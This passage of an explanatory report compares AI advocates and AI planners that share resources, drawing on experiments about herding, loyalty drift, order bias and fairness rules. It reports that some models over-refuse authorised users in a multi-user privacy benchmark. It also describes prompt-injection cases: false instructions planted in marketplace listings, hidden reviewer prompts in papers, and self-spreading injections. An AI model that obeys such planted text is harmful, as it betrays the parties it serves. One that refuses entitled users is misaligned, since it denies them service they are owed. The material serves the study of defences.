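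Groups of 20 people who read the same tip and warning averaged 62 minutes. They did well because they disagreed; only 11 of 120 people avoided the recommended road more than 90% of the time, compared with 98 of 100 agents in groups of the same size.

When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents' sameness put them at a disadvantage. The people learned to take the empty road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If those agents had been driving for clients, the clients would have done better to choose their own routes.

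The size of the effect depends on the model. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the recommended road more often, but added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their trips. Turning on reasoning cut GPT-5.4-mini's average trip with the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, and averaged 92 minutes. All the agents had instructions to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing. Ezaki and colleagues didn't mix models within a group, so nobody knows how much variety would help.

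In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, the same researchers found a similar failure with computing jobs. Nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to submit it. One server could take six jobs and the other could take two. The larger server had just recovered from a failure, and all the agents saw a record of a successful job there. If seven agents had chosen the larger server and two the smaller, eight jobs would have been finished.

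Four of the five models sent nearly every job to the larger server, so they left the smaller one idle and finished about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favored the smaller server and finished 4.9 jobs. If each agent had independently chosen the larger server with 74% probability, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised the average to 7.25 finished jobs for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini. When all nine agents received the same number, Sol averaged only 5.1 and Gemini 5.5. The numbers helped only by giving the agents a reason to act differently from one another. They made little or no difference to Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

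Giving agents different information also shortened travel times on the roads. In groups of 20 agents, travel time averaged 71 minutes when all saw the previous day's travel times, 95 minutes when all got the tip and warning, and 65 minutes when five got the tip and warning and the other 15 saw the travel times. Someone who controls only what the agents read can therefore relieve some of the crowding without assigning anyone to a road.

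### What a planner would still miss

A planner that controls the resource avoids failed deals and circular waits because it has nobody to bargain with or block, and it avoids accidental crowding because it can send two identical jobs to different servers. It also has no reason to put one user's consumption ahead of everyone else's supply. But it can still be short-sighted or rely on an outdated report.

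An earlier stage of the server experiment shows how much a status report can affect agents' choices. The larger server had recovered, but the report was two rounds old and still listed it as down. The agents had so far used only the smaller server, and in 1,152 decisions Luna and Haiku never tried the larger one. The researchers then added 69 words explaining that the server could recover. With a detailed report that dated each reading, Haiku's agents then tried it 99% of the time and Luna's 58%. With a shorter report of the same figures, both tried it about 1% of the time.

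A planner reading the same report could make the same mistake for all the users at once. But it could also test the server with one job and send the others to the one known to be working. Haiku's agents couldn't arrange that, and in 11 of 12 groups they abandoned the smaller server completely.

A planner prevents crowding only among the users it serves. If three hospital groups each have a planner, and the planners all run on the same model and read the same supply bulletin, they could all send their orders to the same warehouse.

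## Experiments on the loyalty of AI advocates and the neutrality of AI planners

To be useful, an advocate must keep pressing its party's claim, and a planner must favor a party only when its welfare rule requires it. The law students and forensic experts in the legal experiments became too partisan once they had a side. AI advocates can have the opposite problem and drift toward the other parties' positions. AI planners can let irrelevant details, such as a person's job title, affect their decisions. Another party can also mislead either kind of AI by planting text for it to read.

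### Advocates that lose sight of their party

In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents keep their priorities when they discuss a clinic's appointment schedule. An intake agent spoke for quick access to care, a provider agent for a sustainable workload, and a scheduler agent for full use of the clinic's time. Each agent rated, from 1 to 9, the importance of three criteria that a schedule has to balance: patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime. The researchers converted the ratings into percentage weights.

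The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In some runs they exchanged only numbers, and in others they also exchanged reasons and objections. For comparison, a formula with no agents involved moved every rating 35% of the way toward the group average each round.

To measure loyalty, Boresta and colleagues compared the weight an agent put on its own role's criterion with the average weight the other two agents put on it. For example, if the intake agent gives waiting time 50% and the others average 40%, the difference is 10 percentage points. They made twelve comparisons, one for each of the three agents under each of four conditions: an ordinary day, long waits, heavy overtime, and no information about the clinic.

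| | Agent clearly favors its own criterion | No clear difference | Agent clearly favors it less than the others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging numbers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging numbers and reasons | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After averaging by formula | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Discussion erased or reversed most of the differences between roles, even though every prompt repeated the agent's role. The formula necessarily gets a perfect score because it moves all the ratings the same fraction of the way toward their average, which shrinks the gaps between them without changing their order.

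Discussion also made the agents less responsive to conditions at the clinic. Before discussion, they rated waiting time 0.59 points higher on average when the description showed waits 25 to 40 minutes longer. The increase was 0.29 points after they exchanged numbers and 0.19 after they also exchanged reasons. They seem to have focused more on one another than on the clinic. In the last two rounds, 96% of their valid responses cited another agent's argument, but 9% of the responses about days with long waits cited the average waiting time.

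Continued disagreement did not show that the agents were loyal to their parties either. On days with heavy overtime, the spread of the agents' weights roughly doubled during discussion. An operator who saw them still arguing might have wrongly assumed that each was still defending its party.

Agents debating factual questions conform in much the same way, but a known answer can expose their mistake. A patient may never find out that their advocate has adopted the provider's priorities. The discussions used only one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and ten invented clinics, and larger models may be more loyal. The researchers also had no ratings from real patients or staff, so they could not tell whether even the original weights were right.

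*Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner et al., 2026) proposes but does not test a design for recommendation systems that would avoid this kind of drift. Each party's agent ranks the options without seeing the other agents' policies, and a voting rule combines the rankings. However, agents that never talk can't share facts, which was a large part of the trouble on the computing cluster. A system could instead let the agents pool their facts first, then record separately what each party wants and combine those statements by formula.

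### Choices that depend on what comes first

Boresta and colleagues also tried to infer agents' priorities from their choices. Agents speaking for patients, physicians or hospital operations chose between two ways of running a minor injuries unit, one with shorter waits and the other requiring fewer opening hours. The researchers presented each pair twice, in opposite orders, so an agent with a firm preference would choose the same option both times.

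| Role | Same choice in both orders, 9B model | Same choice in both orders, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 26% | 35% |
| Physician | 19% | 29% |
| Operations | 23% | 61% |

The agents mostly chose whichever option came first. Even the larger model did so 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the role. In a separate test where one option was better by both criteria, the smaller model chose the worse option in 6 of 30 comparisons, always when the better one came second. The larger model never chose the worse option.

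Chance explains some of the inconsistency, since agents shown the same pair in the same order again repeated their choice only 75% to 90% of the time. Both models also ran with their reasoning mode off. But an advocate like this could give up its party's preferred plan because a rival's plan was listed first, and a planner could make the same mistake. An operator can ask every question with the options in both orders and treat a changed answer as no preference.

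### Standing in for a particular person

Speaking for patients in general is easier than speaking for one patient with unusual wishes. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to stand in for individuals. The researchers used records of discussions among groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a statement meant to win broad approval, each person criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it.

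The researchers trained two models on the critiques of 1,828 people, then had them write critiques on behalf of 462 others. The models received each person's opinion and the draft statement. One person had objected that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people away. The larger model's critique made the same point, while the smaller model's critique only agreed with the draft.

Jarrett and colleagues judged a stand-in by whether it led the mediator to a statement that suited the person as well as the one their own critique would have produced. By this standard, replacing people with the trained models did little or no harm, while untrained models made the results significantly worse.

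The standard depends on the mediator, however, and this one tended to disregard unusual critiques. A careless stand-in for someone with an unusual view could score almost as well as a faithful one, because the mediator would have ignored the person anyway. Another model estimated how much people would like each statement, without asking them. The stand-ins also wrote only one critique each, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would stay loyal through three rounds of discussion.

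### Which welfare rule an AI planner follows

A planner that isn't given a welfare rule has to choose one. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, studied which rules models follow when they allocate goods that can't be split. In an example based on theirs, Ana values a desk at 45, a lamp at 20 and a chair at 35, while Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Aim | Ana gets | Ben gets | Value to Ana and Ben |
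|---|---|---|---|
| Equal values | Chair | Desk | 35 and 35 |
| No envy | Desk | Lamp | 45 and 40 |
| Largest minimum | Desk | Lamp and chair | 45 and 65 |
| Largest total | Desk and chair | Lamp | 80 and 40 |

A division is free of envy if neither person would rather have the other's share. Here that means leaving the chair unused, because giving it to either of them would make the other envious.

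Hosseini and Khanna gave problems of this kind to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked each model 100 times for the fairest division. People given the same problems in an earlier study often chose the most equal division, but the models rarely did unless it had another advantage, such as avoiding envy. When the instructions didn't ask for fairness, the models tended to maximize the total.

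Yet when the researchers offered a list of possible divisions, GPT-4o and Claude consistently chose equal ones. The same model therefore applied different welfare rules depending on whether it had to work out a division or pick one. Perhaps equal divisions are harder to find than to recognize. All four models also changed their answers when the researchers cast them as one of the people sharing the goods, but being given that role had no detectable effect on the human subjects.

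These models date from 2024, and newer ones may choose differently. But if the wording of a request can change which welfare rule the planner uses, an operator who asks only for a fair division doesn't know which rule that will be.

A planner with a stated rule can still apply it badly. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) asked three open models to choose public projects for a community, winning as much voter approval as possible within a budget. Each of the 24 problems had 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. The researchers compared the models with a simple program that funds projects in order of votes per dollar.

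| What the planner received | Plans that followed the rules | Voter approval, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|
| Votes as numbers | 80% | 67% |
| Votes described in words | 75% | 70% |
| No votes, only facts about the voters such as age and education | 72% | 68% |

These are averages over the three models and three sets of instructions. The best combination reached 90% of the program's result, but 22% of its plans broke the rules, for instance by exceeding the budget. In one case, a model stopped after spending $137,000 of $500,000, while the program spent $481,400.

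Damle and Faltings take the last row as a sign that models can infer what people want. It may also mean that the models made poor use of the votes when they had them. Voters would have little reason to take part if the planner did just as well without their votes. Guessing what people want from their age and education also risks stereotyping them. A newer model could avoid most of these errors by running the simple program itself. The model would then turn people's written requests into numbers for the program.

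### Serving several people at once

An AI planner also has to keep track of who said what and who is allowed to know what. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tested 26 models on this. The table shows the results for four of the newer ones.

| Model | Privacy score | Service to authorized users | Meetings arranged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4% |
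| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5% |

An agent can earn a perfect privacy score by refusing everyone, so the first two columns should be read together. GPT-5.6-Sol revealed almost nothing to people who weren't entitled to the information, but it often refused people who were. Privacy scores also tended to fall during long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth.

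Much of the difficulty in scheduling meetings came from dealing with several people. When four older models instead dealt with a single organizer who had everyone's calendars, their success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, even though the participants and their constraints stayed the same. The coordinator on the computing cluster had a similar advantage, so a planner that has to gather the requests itself would probably do worse.

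One user's behavior can also affect the service that others get. All four older models served authorized users better when nobody else was in the conversation, apparently because the presence of others led the models to treat everyone as suspect. The gap was largest for GPT-5.2, which scored 99.5 with authorized users alone and 60.3 when others, including people trying to extract secrets, were present.

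Another test checked whether models deferred to rank. The researchers told the models that authority depended on who owned a task, not on job titles, and usually gave the most authority to a junior employee or intern. Three models followed this rule as well as they did when titles and authority matched. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly deferred to senior titles. A planner that did this could favor a director's request over a more valuable one from an intern.

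These tests all supply the rule and check whether the agent follows it, so they don't show how well an agent would weigh people's competing interests on its own.

### Stronger, faster and dishonest opponents

A party with a weak AI advocate is at a disadvantage. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI buyers and sellers bargained over consumer products, and users' results differed significantly depending on which model represented them. Some agents also overspent or accepted unreasonable deals.

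*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advocates can resist dishonest sellers. In a simulated market, AI assistants shopped on behalf of customers, and other agents represented restaurants or contractors. Some businesses put misleading text in their descriptions, such as invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, or false instructions addressed to the assistants.

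Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, although the most forceful false instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and often sent all of their payments to the dishonest business when given false instructions.

All of the models favored the first offer. As assistants, they accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. Even Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time under some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

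Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are no better, but customers also did worse when their assistants had more businesses to choose from. In one market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect this was partly because the assistants tended to accept early offers.

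On the computing cluster, advocates with this habit would let whoever spoke first set the terms. If Viktor's agent immediately proposed running all ten of his experiments, the others might agree before Nadia's agent opened its file of projections. A rule that nobody may accept a proposal until every party has made one would remove the advantage of proposing first.

### Instructions planted for a planner or judge

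A planner has to read what the parties write, so any of them can try to hide instructions for it in their text. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 scientific papers from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. The instructions were in white text or tiny type that a human reader would miss. One author defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who let AI do their work. Places at major conferences are limited, so a paper accepted this way would take a place from another. Nikkei did not establish whether the instructions changed any decisions.

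A planted instruction differs from an ordinary false claim because it attacks the welfare rule itself. If Clinic C exaggerates its waiting list, the planner can ask for records. If C's request contains hidden text telling the planner to put C first, records of C's needs would not reveal it. A safer system would accept requests only as numbers in fixed fields and have a program apply the rule. This would prevent C from giving the planner instructions, though C could still lie about the numbers.

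Screening requests before the planner sees them is less reliable. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tested screening by removing every request except those from the highest-ranking users, which the agent should have followed. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 15 points, but Qwen3-30B's fell by 5, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The removed requests may have contained context that the agent needed.

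Rival advocates have a reason to look for planted text and point it out, which gives a judge some protection that a lone planner lacks. This works only if the advocates can see the original files, including anything invisible on the page. But an AI judge also has to read the advocates' arguments, which gives the advocates a chance to plant text of their own.

### How far the damage spreads

To compare the two designs, suppose four parties share a resource and each agent has a 5% chance of being compromised. Suppose also that advocates fail independently and that a compromised advocate harms only its own party.

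| | One planner | Four advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one party is harmed | 5% | 18.5% |
| Chance that all four are harmed | 5% | Less than 0.001% |
| Average number of parties harmed | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under these assumptions, advocates cause trouble more often, but a compromised planner does much wider damage. The average harm is the same.

Advocates lose this advantage if they all fail at once. Four advocates running on the same model may all be misled by the same text, as the shopping assistants could be when they read the same dishonest description. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari showed that a malicious instruction can also copy itself from one agent to the next through their messages.

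The damage a compromised advocate can do also depends on its powers. On the cluster, any agent could cancel any job, so one compromised advocate could have done as much damage as a compromised planner. Where all the advocates must agree, a compromised one can impose the default outcome on everyone by refusing every deal.

The planner's 5% risk may also be too low, because the planner reads text from all four parties. If each party independently has a 5% chance of planting an instruction that works, the planner's risk rises to 18.5%, and one such instruction could affect every party's share.

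Limits that the planner can't change would reduce the damage. Suppose three clinics share ten units, and a separate program guarantees each clinic at least three. Clinic C, which could use six, could then get no more than four by manipulating the planner. However, the guarantee lowers the largest possible total value from 38 to 35, even when nobody cheats.
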